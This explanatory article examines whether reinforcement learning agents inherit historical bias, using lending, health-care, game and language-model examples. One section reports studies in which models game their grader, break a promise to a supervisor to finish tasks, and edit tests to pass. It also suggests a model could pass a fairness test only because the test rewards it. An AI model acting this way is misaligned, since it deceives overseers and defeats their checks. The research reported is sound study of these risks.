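# Do Reinforcement Learning Agents Inherit Historical Bias?

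## What would it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to inherit bias?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions from the rewards that follow its actions. Developers have applied it to pricing, hiring, recommendation and the training of language models. In supervised learning, by contrast, a model learns to reproduce labelled examples, such as a loan officer's past approvals and refusals, and can also reproduce any prejudice in them. An agent that learns from reward has no such examples to copy, at least in the textbook case, so it is reasonable to ask whether past biases can reach it at all.

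Car loans make a convenient case. Khraishi and Okhrati (2022), in *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit*, trained an agent to set interest rates from the records of about 200,000 applications that an online lender in the United States had approved. For each application the agent receives a *state*, the information available at the moment of decision: here a credit score, the size and length of the loan, the type of car, competitors' rates and other features, sixteen in all. Its *action* is the interest rate it offers. The *reward* is the number that training tries to make as large as possible over time, in this case the expected profit on the loan:

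reward = P(accept) × [(1 − PD) × (payments − capital cost) − PD × LGD × capital cost]

P(accept) is the chance that the applicant takes the offer, PD is the chance of default, and LGD is the share of the money the lender loses in a default. Khraishi and Okhrati set LGD at 50% for everyone. In an invented example, an offer with total payments of $23,000, a capital cost of $21,000, a 5% chance of default and a 40% chance of acceptance has a reward of $550.

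The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward if it follows a given policy, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a dollar of profit two steps away counts as 81 cents. An agent that maximises value may therefore accept a poor reward now for better ones later. Some problems don't involve planning ahead. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes simple settings such as the *contextual bandit*, in which the agent observes a case, chooses an action and receives the reward for that action only.

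An agent can learn *online*, by acting and then adjusting its policy to the results. A lender that trained an agent this way would lose money on mispriced loans. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives hospital dosing and central bank interest rates as cases where experiments would be impossible or too costly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines *offline* learning as learning from a fixed set of records, with the agent trying nothing new until training is over. The human or machine whose decisions produced those records is called the *logging policy*.

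The car-loan agent learned offline, and on applications that Khraishi and Okhrati had held back from training, it raised expected profit by about 21% over the lender's own prices. That estimate depends on a model of how customers respond to price, and with other such models the gain ranged from 5% to 24%. The agent's prices differed from the lender's by less than 15% on average. Khraishi and Okhrati warn that an agent that learns from past pricing decisions may recreate the biases in them. Nobody knows whether this one did, because they could find no information on how the lender had set its prices, and they compared profits and prices but not groups of borrowers.

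### Three meanings of "bias"

The question is difficult partly because "bias" has several meanings. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) call "biased" an overloaded term in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, and *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) notes that researchers tend to use "bias" and "unfairness" interchangeably. Arguments about learning agents mix at least three meanings, each of which can occur without the other two: statistical error, group disparity and path dependence.

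*Statistical error* is a systematic gap between an estimate and the true quantity. The car-loan records contained no default probabilities, so Khraishi and Okhrati estimated them from credit scores, using data that was not specific to car loans, and they expect the estimates to overstate the risk. If the overstatement is the same for every applicant and the groups contain the same mix of risks, the agent misjudges everyone alike, and no group fares worse than another. The error is also not due to chance, since any agent trained with these numbers would have it.

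A *group disparity* is a measured difference in how a policy treats groups, and it can exist even when every estimate is exact. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of job-market discrimination that raises women's actual credit risk. A lender that measures this risk perfectly and prices it correctly will charge women more on average, whichever loans it made first. Whether that is unfair is a separate judgement about which inequalities a lender ought to correct. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) uses "bias" for the fact and "fairness" for the judgement.

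*Path dependence* means that an agent's final behavior depends on the order and accidents of its experience. Suppose 48-month and 60-month loans earn the lender exactly the same. An agent that tries 48 months first and sees a run of good repayments may keep offering 48 months permanently, though with different luck it would have settled on 60. Its choice can still be an accident even if its estimates for both terms become exact and it treats every group alike.

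At a real lender, the three can easily occur together. A few unlucky defaults in a small group may lower the agent's estimate for the whole group. The agent then stops lending to that group, so the repayments that would have corrected the estimate never arrive.

### Measuring a disparity

The two commonest measures are easiest to see with a lender that only approves or refuses. *Demographic parity* holds when the lender approves the same share of each group. *Equal opportunity*, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as a better criterion, holds when the lender approves the same share of those in each group who would repay. In symbols, with D = 1 for approval, Y = 1 for repayment and A for the group:

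- demographic parity: P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)
- equal opportunity: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

The figures below are invented. Both policies face the same applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| **Policy 1:** approved | 68 | 50 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 64 of 80 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
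| **Policy 2:** approved | 60 | 60 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 56 of 80 (70%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |

Policy 1 satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity, and Policy 2 does the reverse. A lender could satisfy both criteria by approving 64 people in each group, including 80% of the good payers in each, but it would have to approve none of the 20 future defaulters in group A and 24 of the 50 in group B. Mitchell and colleagues report that if future defaulters must also have the same chance of approval in both groups, all three conditions can hold only if the groups repay at the same rate or the lender's predictions are worthless.

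Hardt and colleagues calculated how much profit a lender would make under each rule, using a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. A single cut-off for all races gave 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8% and demographic parity 69.8%. Among people who would not default, the single cut-off made it much harder for black people to qualify than for white or Asian people. A working lender would find it harder to fill in the "would repay" row of the table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels.

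### Inheriting, amplifying and creating

*Historical bias* is a group difference or skew, in the data or in the world, that past decisions or injustices produced. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use the term more narrowly, for the unwanted patterns that remain even when measurement and sampling are perfect. In 2018 women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would be accurate but perhaps still undesirable. They call sparse data on a group "representation bias" and faulty proxies "measurement bias". The broader definition also covers these problems when past treatment caused them. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, a lender that counts only loans repaid to banks will underrate immigrants who used to borrow informally.

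Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity can show whether a gap is historical. Hardt and colleagues proved a result of this kind with two imaginary lenders. One improves its predictions with a feature that only marks the group, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. The other uses only wealth, which differs between groups and directly determines repayment. Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that group, score and repayment have the same joint distribution in both cases. No test based only on those three quantities can distinguish the lenders, though most people would judge them differently.

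Saying that an agent *inherits* a bias is therefore a claim about causes. It means that past decisions or past inequality left a trace in the agent's policy that would have been absent had the history been different. Suppose the old lender's staff charged group B one percentage point more than group A at equal risk. Suppose also that one agent learns from those records and a second learns from the records that fair-minded staff would have left. If the first agent overcharges group B and the second does not, the first has inherited the surcharge. Nobody can rerun a real lender's past, which is a large part of why this field relies so heavily on simulations. Lee and colleagues chose synthetic data so that they could evaluate outcomes that no real lender can observe.

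Under this definition, an agent can inherit bias without copying past decisions. An agent that charges women more for loans because job-market discrimination has made them riskier borrowers inherits a bias from the world, even if no lender ever mistreated them. Lee and colleagues also point out that a bank has fewer records of people whom banks used to turn away, so its predictions about them are less certain. An agent that avoids applicants with uncertain predictions will keep excluding them.

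Inheriting a bias differs from amplifying or creating one. If the old surcharge on group B was one point and the agent also charges group B one extra point, it has inherited the bias. If it charges half a point extra, it has inherited part of the bias, and if it charges two, it has amplified it. If the staff charged both groups the same and the groups carry the same risk, but the agent charges one of them more, it has created a bias, perhaps from a few unlucky early loans. People who object that "the data was fair" and people who object that "the algorithm was neutral" are often arguing about different cases.

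### Where decisions re-enter the data

Amplifying or creating bias usually requires a *feedback loop*, in which a system's decisions shape the data it learns from next. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these loops into five types by what the decision changes. The paper reviews work on machine learning decisions in general, most of it on supervised learning, but the lending examples apply equally to an agent that learns from reward.

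| Loop | What the decision changes | In lending | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | who turns up | people from a group with many refusals stop applying | representation |
| Individual | the person's real circumstances | a loan alters a borrower's ability to repay | historical |
| Feature | the measurements of the person | a credit score rises after repayment and falls after default | measurement |
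| Model | the training data | only approved loans add repayment records | representation |
| Outcome | the result that the lender records | a high rate for a "risky" borrower makes default more likely | measurement |

Pagan and colleagues link historical bias, in Suresh and Guttag's narrower sense, to the individual feedback loop. This loop changes people themselves, so one unlucky decision long ago can leave a person worse off, and the disadvantage will then appear in even perfectly accurate data as a fact about that person.

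A feedback loop can reduce bias as well as add to it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups, repeatedly retraining a simple supervised model. In their individual loop, recommendations pulled users' interests further apart, and an existing difference between the groups grew. In their sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. The groups began almost equal in size, but one fell from 504 members to 89 after 10,000 steps. That imbalance was new, but it grew out of a real difference, since the shrinking group was less interested in the item on offer. In their feature loop, the system began by underestimating one group's interest, and new data on those users' clicks removed the error.

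In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a sampling loop into a simulated lender that uses reinforcement learning. Their agent approves or refuses each applicant, and its reward is the interest on repaid loans minus the principal of defaulted ones. People's willingness to apply depends on the decisions they have seen. When Palit and colleagues trained the agent to meet equal opportunity, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When they instead trained it to equalise the two groups' wealth, nearly everyone received a loan. A lender can therefore pass a fairness test on its current applicants while its decisions change who applies.

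An agent that trains once on fixed records creates none of these feedback loops during training. But the logging policy may have created several of them while the records were being collected, and new ones can start once the lender deploys the agent and retrains it on the results.

Bias can reach an agent by these routes:

- **the reward**, when a measurable stand-in for what the designers care about (a *proxy reward*) favours one group;
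- **early training**, when first experiences fix later behaviour;
- **too little exploration**, when the agent seldom tries an action to learn about it because another looks better now;
- **logged data**, when the records hold the choices and blind spots of an earlier decision-maker;
- **feedback loops**, when the agent's decisions shape its next round of data;
- **human raters**, when people's comparisons of answers supply the reward, as in the training of language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

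## Does learning from reward instead of human examples keep bias out?

The best evidence that learning from reward can keep human bias out comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo Lee, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 international titles. Part of that program had first learned to predict human experts' moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) then presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It began with random moves, played against itself for three days and then beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

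AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. From a position on the board, the network produces p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a forecast of the result. Before each move the program also runs a search. It simulates 1,600 continuations with the network's help and arrives at a second, usually better, set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the result z is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

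loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty on large weights

The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games this way in its first three days. The formula contains no human moves, so the habits of human players cannot enter the training directly.

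Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and some hand-built features. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences and later came to prefer variations that no professional had known. Self-play therefore removed the habit of playing conventional openings, if that habit counts as a bias that Go players hand down.

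Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the lesson beyond games in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that an agent that learns from human answers can inherit the errors in them. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on that of 1,000 years ago, by God. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world, and an agent would have to do the same. Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert scores an action without waiting for its consequences, because an agent with such a reward cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. For example, an expert who scores a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while a person who eats the cake and reports on it supplies a grounded reward.

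In lending, there is a serious argument that learning from reward can correct a prejudice when it consists of a false belief. Suppose a lender's staff wrongly believe that people in group B seldom repay. A model that copies the staff's refusals will copy the mistake. An agent rewarded for repayment will find that people in group B repay as often as everyone else, provided it lends to enough of them.

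### What the Go result depended on

Go has an exact reward, since the players want to win and the rules determine who has won. Even so, the designers had to choose a scoring rule for training. The scoring rules that people use are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so Silver and colleagues trained the program with Tromp-Taylor scoring and played the matches under Chinese rules. The training reward was therefore a close substitute for the real one, though the difference was evidently harmless.

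Go also has a perfect simulator, because its rules determine which position follows each move. No such rules determine what happens to a person after they get or are refused a loan. A lender that wants to simulate borrowers has to build the simulator from records of past borrowers, so the simulator inherits any distortions in those records. The car-loan agent's estimated profit, for example, varied with the model of how customers respond to price.

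Finally, the trials were practically unlimited, and losing a game did no harm. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games, and random noise in its search meant that it might try any legal move. A lender can't make 29 million experimental loans, and a hospital can't go back and treat the same patient differently to compare the results.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge much of this. They write that earlier agents never made the move from simulators with precise rewards to open-ended problems with ill-defined ones. One of their newer examples, the mathematics program AlphaProof, also has an exact reward, because a formal system checks its proofs. It trained on about 100,000 human-made proofs before producing 100 million of its own. For open-ended problems, they expect plenty of grounded signals, including cost, profit, likes, visits, income and exam results. These all measure consequences,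 but several also depend on how people have treated one another.

### Stand-ins for what the designers want

Outside games, designers usually have to settle for a proxy reward. A proxy reflects historical bias when past treatment of one group has changed how the proxy relates to the real aim for that group.

Clicks, for instance, are a common stand-in for satisfaction. Suppose an agent chooses which job adverts to show and gets a reward of 1 for each click. Women whose applications for senior posts have failed many times may stop clicking on such adverts, though they would be as pleased with the job as men would. The agent then learns to show those adverts to men. Being hired can similarly stand in for ability. If recruiters demand more of women, an agent rewarded whenever its candidate gets the job will put forward men, including some less able than the women it passes over. Recruiters'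 decisions determine the agent's reward even though it has no examples of them to imitate.

The clearest real case is medical. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Programs of this type score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The one in the study was a supervised model that used insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year, without using race as an input. The study compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

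The program predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The program scored them alike because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to several likely causes: poverty makes it harder to see a doctor even with insurance, some doctors perceive Black patients differently, and many Black patients distrust the health system. Some researchers trace that distrust to the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

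The effect on patients was large. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used data on illnesses that no program would have in advance, so they also trained new models that differed only in what they were trained to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

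Ordinary checks would probably not have caught the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost, which is reliable and easy to measure, would have passed a conventional validity test. Doctors who saw the scores and could influence enrolment corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band.

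An agent learns from its reward much as a supervised model learns from its labels, so bias in the reward should affect an agent that learns by trial and error in the same way. Suppose a contextual bandit enrols patients and receives each patient's later medical cost as its reward. If a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on group A and $1,600 on group B, a group B patient with five conditions brings the same $8,000 reward as a group A patient with four. Even if the agent enrolled every kind of patient a million times, its estimates would settle on those amounts. (In reality, the extra care would also change the costs, but the gap in spending would remain.) More experience can make the agent's reward estimates more accurate without revealing that the reward measures the wrong thing.

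Silver and Sutton propose a reward that combines several grounded signals and changes with users' feedback, so that designers can correct a bad reward by trial and error, though without any guarantee. The medical case partly supports them, since a better label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. But someone had to notice the fault first, and Obermeyer and colleagues could do so because they had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as costs. Outsiders rarely get such data about a commercial program. Users' feedback would have been a poor substitute, because patients the program passed over had little reason to know it.

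### An accurate reward in an unequal world

An agent may still discriminate even when its reward is exactly right, if group membership actually predicts something relevant to its decisions. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*. It means judging people by a visible trait because it correlates with a quality that is harder to see, and it can happen without any dislike of the group.

Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, built a simple video game to see whether agents learn bias from reward alone. Six players race across a river in boats that need two rowers each, to collect apples, which are the reward. A player can paddle, which is fast if both rowers do it, or flail, which is slow and takes half a point from a partner who paddles. An agent that paddles therefore needs a partner who also paddles. Before a race, it can see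 each player's colour, purple or teal, and a small badge that identifies the player until the end of the episode. It can see who paddles only during a race.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues first calculated what four strategies would earn in a simplified version. Here k is the number of races, ρ is the chance that the first partner cooperates, R is the payoff for cooperating with a cooperative partner, and S is the payoff for cooperating with an uncooperative one. The last two columns use their values of ρ = 0.5, R = 3 and S = 0.

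| Strategy | Total payoff | 2 races | 8 races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose by colour and never leave a partner | k(ρR + (1 − ρ)S) | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Choose by colour, but leave a partner who flails | kR − ((1 − ρ)/ρ)(1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ)(R − S) | 3.75 | 21.0 |
| Choose the first partner by colour, watch everyone, then choose only cooperators | (k − 1)R + ρR + (1 − ρ)S | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Know the cooperators from the start | kR | 6.0 | 24.0 |

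An agent that watches how each individual behaves earns more than one that chooses by colour alone, especially over many races. By these formulas, the difference is (k − 1)(1 − ρ)(R − S), which is 10.5 points over eight races. The advantage shrinks as colour becomes a better guide to behaviour, falling to 4.2 points when ρ is 0.8.

They then trained real agents, each among 20 fixed programs. Half of the programs were purple and half teal, and half paddled and half flailed. Only the link between colour and behaviour varied, in eleven steps from every purple program paddling and every teal one flailing to the reverse. Each trained agent then played 50 episodes with unfamiliar partners whose colour did not predict their behaviour.

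Agents from the unequal communities still chose by colour. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues scored each agent on an index that measures how far its choice of partners follows colour, minus how far it follows behaviour. Random choice gives a score between −10 and 10, and choosing purely by colour gives between 28 and 48. Agents from the most biased communities came close to the maximum. Some agents had a memory component called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries information from one moment to the next, and it made a difference to the average scores:

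| | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|
| 2 races, no memory | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| 2 races, with memory | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| 8 races, no memory | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| 8 races, with memory | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Only agents with memory discriminated less in the last race than in the first, and even they did not reliably pick cooperators after eight races. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues judge that all the agents played more like the first strategy in the payoff table than the second. In training, colour was a useful clue for the first race. After that, the agents could have earned more by attending to behaviour, but they largely failed to learn to do so. The reward therefore explains only part of the discrimination.

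The result for less biased communities is more encouraging, because discrimination fell roughly in proportion to the community's bias. In theory, a small improvement in the community should change nothing, since an agent should take full advantage of even a slight link between colour and behaviour. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the agent hedges because a weak link is unreliable in any one episode, with only five partners drawn at random. Their fixed programs don't capture the danger that exclusion can change people, since being shunned can't turn a paddler into a flailer. The researchers limit their claims to statistical discrimination and say that its share in real societal discrimination is unknown.

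The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 use agents built on language models, and most of them don't train the agents on reward. Guo and Xu (2025), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, put such agents in a simulated workplace with neutral starting conditions and found that stereotypes still formed, and grew stronger with more rounds and a hierarchy. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), agents choosing a collaborator relied heavily on personality labels, even when the instructions said that all candidates were equally capable. But a neutral scenario doesn't make a language model neutral, because the model has already learned from human text. Findings from such simulations may also be unreliable. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites an audit in which most reported group effects vanished or reversed under proper controls. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination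 and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents that learn from one another, but they build the prejudice in and ask how it spreads.

### Agents that learn what the grader rewards

The rowing agents' only information about how the game awarded points was the points themselves. A language model can learn facts about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. They measured it at four points in one run of reinforcement learning, without safety training, on OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

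A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of o3 on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, and another's said the reverse. If the first copy then used single quotation marks more often than the second, the model was following the grader's preference over the leadership's. Højmark and colleagues repeated this with other coding habits, and with users or European law in place of the leadership. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to follow the grader grew from the early to the late versions of o3. When the documents instead described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the leadership,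 the balance between them changed comparatively little.

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leadership that wanted honesty, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When the roles were reversed, it broke it 9% of the time. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers think longer training has this effect because working out what the grader rewards helps in almost any task. Their evidence comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, and it does not concern social groups.

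Work by Højmark and colleagues suggests that a flawed grader can do more damage than an ordinary proxy reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks with a grader that accepted any solution that passed the tests, and the model learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues found that the average shift in its coding style towards the grader's preference had risen from 33 to 86 percentage points, although their documents never mentioned editing tests. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. A flawed grader may therefore teach a model a general habit of pleasing graders, as well as how to exploit the particular flaw.

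Graders can also be demographically biased. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a reward model scored the same answer higher for the white version of a prompt than for the Black version in 69% of comparisons. A model that has learned such a preference could apply it in situations that weren't in its training, even if it also has information that its developers want equal treatment. Nobody has shown this for group bias. If it does happen, the 9% figure complicates testing, because the same late version of o3 mostly kept its promise when its documents said that the grader rewarded honesty. A model could likewise treat groups equally in a fairness test because it has learned that the test rewards equal treatment. To find out, an auditor would have to change what the model has learned about its grader and check whether it still treats groups equally.

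## How strongly does early training fix what an agent does later?

Two agents with the same reward can learn to behave differently, because an agent's early behaviour determines much of the experience it later learns from. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with supervised learning, where the training data stay fixed. Most research on early training uses simulated robots, mazes and arithmetic. Because these tasks don't involve social groups, the research can show how an agent gets stuck in its early behaviour, but not whether it would get stuck on a prejudice.

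### The primacy bias

Many agents store their experience in a memory called a *replay buffer* and train on samples from it repeatedly. This reduces how much new trial and error they need, but they train most on their oldest experience because it has been in the buffer longest. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that agents therefore overfit their first experiences, learning the details too closely, and that this harms their later learning. They named this tendency the *primacy bias*.

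Nikishin and colleagues first tested a simulated four-legged robot that learns to run. The agent normally updates its network once after each step. In one version, they let it collect 100 steps of experience, updated the network 100,000 times using only that data, and then returned to normal training. Almost a million steps later, the agent still had not recovered. They acknowledge that nobody would train a real system like that, but an agent that made only nine updates per step also performed poorly.

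In the second experiment, a new agent with the same design but a fresh, random network received the nine-update agent's buffer. The new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good data but been unable to learn from it. Similarly, a lender's agent could keep misjudging some applicants even though the repayment records might already contain enough evidence to correct the mistake. An auditor who examined only those records would find nothing wrong with them.

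As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues proposed *resetting* the agent. They periodically replaced the weights in the last layers of its network with random values and kept the buffer. They tested this with three algorithms. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, and the Atari games and robots use different scales.

| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
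|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | all | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

Performance drops after each reset, then recovers within a few thousand steps, and on the harder tasks it exceeds its previous level. The buffer makes this possible because the new layers can learn from all of the agent's experience without first training for a long time on the earliest part. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied the buffer as well, performance was much worse. Resets brought no major benefit on a task that the agent already learned reliably.

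Later researchers kept the remedy but revised the explanation, and many now describe the problem as a loss of *plasticity*, the network's ability to go on learning. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar et al., 2023) found that more and more of an agent's artificial neurons become inactive during training. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing et al., 2024) found that when an agent makes many updates on little data, its value estimates grow far too large. The agent trains its estimates partly on its other estimates, so if it overrates an action it has never tried, the error feeds into later estimates. When Hussing and colleagues added a step that keeps the network's internal signals at a fixed size, agents could learn under heavy updating without resets.

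The cause of the primacy bias affects what we can learn from it about prejudice. If overfitting were the only cause, an agent whose first few loans to group B went badly might keep that lesson permanently. But an agent with runaway value estimates has partly lost the ability to learn, and its later decisions may be poor in ways that have little to do with what the first data showed.

Language models may have a similar limit. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, discussed it on the podcast *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to a Chinese summary, 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), he said that a model trained indefinitely from the same starting point eventually stops improving much, and that developers train new base models for this reason.

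### Habits that depend on a familiar route

An agent whose network works perfectly can still learn a bad habit from its own earlier choices. Once it settles on a policy, it sees only the situations that policy leads to, and some coincidental patterns may hold in all of them. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits*.

The main example is a small maze. The agent starts on the left, where it sees a green or purple signal, and has to reach the goal of the same colour on the right. The reward is +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. The agent always observes its position. It sees the signal only at the start but can remember it.

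1. At first the agent moves more or less at random. It can reach any square after either signal, so it needs to remember the signal to choose the right goal.
2. It then learns the quickest routes. After a green signal it goes up and follows the top of the maze, and after a purple one it goes down and follows the bottom.
3. From then on, the agent is in the top row only when the signal was green. In symbols, P(green | top row) = 1 under this policy. Its location now reveals everything the signal did, and the network can ignore the signal at no cost.
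4. Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slide from top to bottom or from bottom to top. An agent that saw green and slid to the bottom now heads for the purple goal.

In this test, trained agents' average rewards fell sharply on the ice. The agents had the information they needed at the start but had stopped using it. The ice only put them on squares they could have reached in the original maze by a different route, but they had stopped going there.

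In the river-race game, agents learned to choose partners by colour, and the researchers had built in the link between colour and behaviour. In the maze, the agent's own policy creates the link between location and signal, so the link can arise without past injustice or any real difference between the cases.

A lender could have the same problem. Suppose an agent sends each applicant to an online form or a branch interview before deciding on the loan, and learns to send everyone with an irregular income to a branch. A branch interview then indicates an irregular income, so the agent can stop looking at income itself. If older customers later start choosing branches themselves, the agent will treat them as irregular earners, creating an age disparity that the lender's old records would not explain. This example is invented, and Suau and colleagues did not test social decisions. They suggest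 some standard methods that may reduce the problem, but offer no complete solution.

### Pretraining as a language model's earliest experience

A language model has learned a great deal before it receives its first reward. Its developers train it to predict text, which produces the *base model*, and then apply reinforcement learning. For mathematics and programming, they often use *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones.

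In a common version of this training, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If all of them fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all eight attempts in a group of eight more than 99% of the time. The model's initial abilities therefore strongly influence what it can learn.

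A derivation in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), on models that end up using a single strategy for everything, makes the influence explicit. Leaving out noise, one training step changes the probability π of a particular solution τ by

Δπ(τ) = η · π(τ) · f(τ)

where η is the size of the training step and f(τ) measures how strongly training favours the solution. If training favours two solutions equally, and the model uses one of them ten times as often, that one gains ten times as much. In addition, f(τ) is larger when the model often produces similar solutions that earn a reward, so common strategies help one another. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses the phrase "rich-get-richer" for dynamics of this kind.

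In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical texts, so that they could tell which text each style of answer came from. After reinforcement learning, a model's answers mostly followed the style of one source, and the other styles faded. Which style dominated depended partly on the size of the model, and not only on how common the style was at the start. Smaller models tended towards solutions written as code, and larger ones towards ordinary language.

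### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether this training can teach a model anything its base model couldn't already do. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after it by *pass@k*, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

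pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more of the problems when given many attempts, often hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made solutions the base model could already reach more likely, and had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached a different result with longer training. Its model trained for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The trained model solved some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains tended to be largest where the original had been weakest. However, the original was not an ordinary base model, because its developers had already trained it on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

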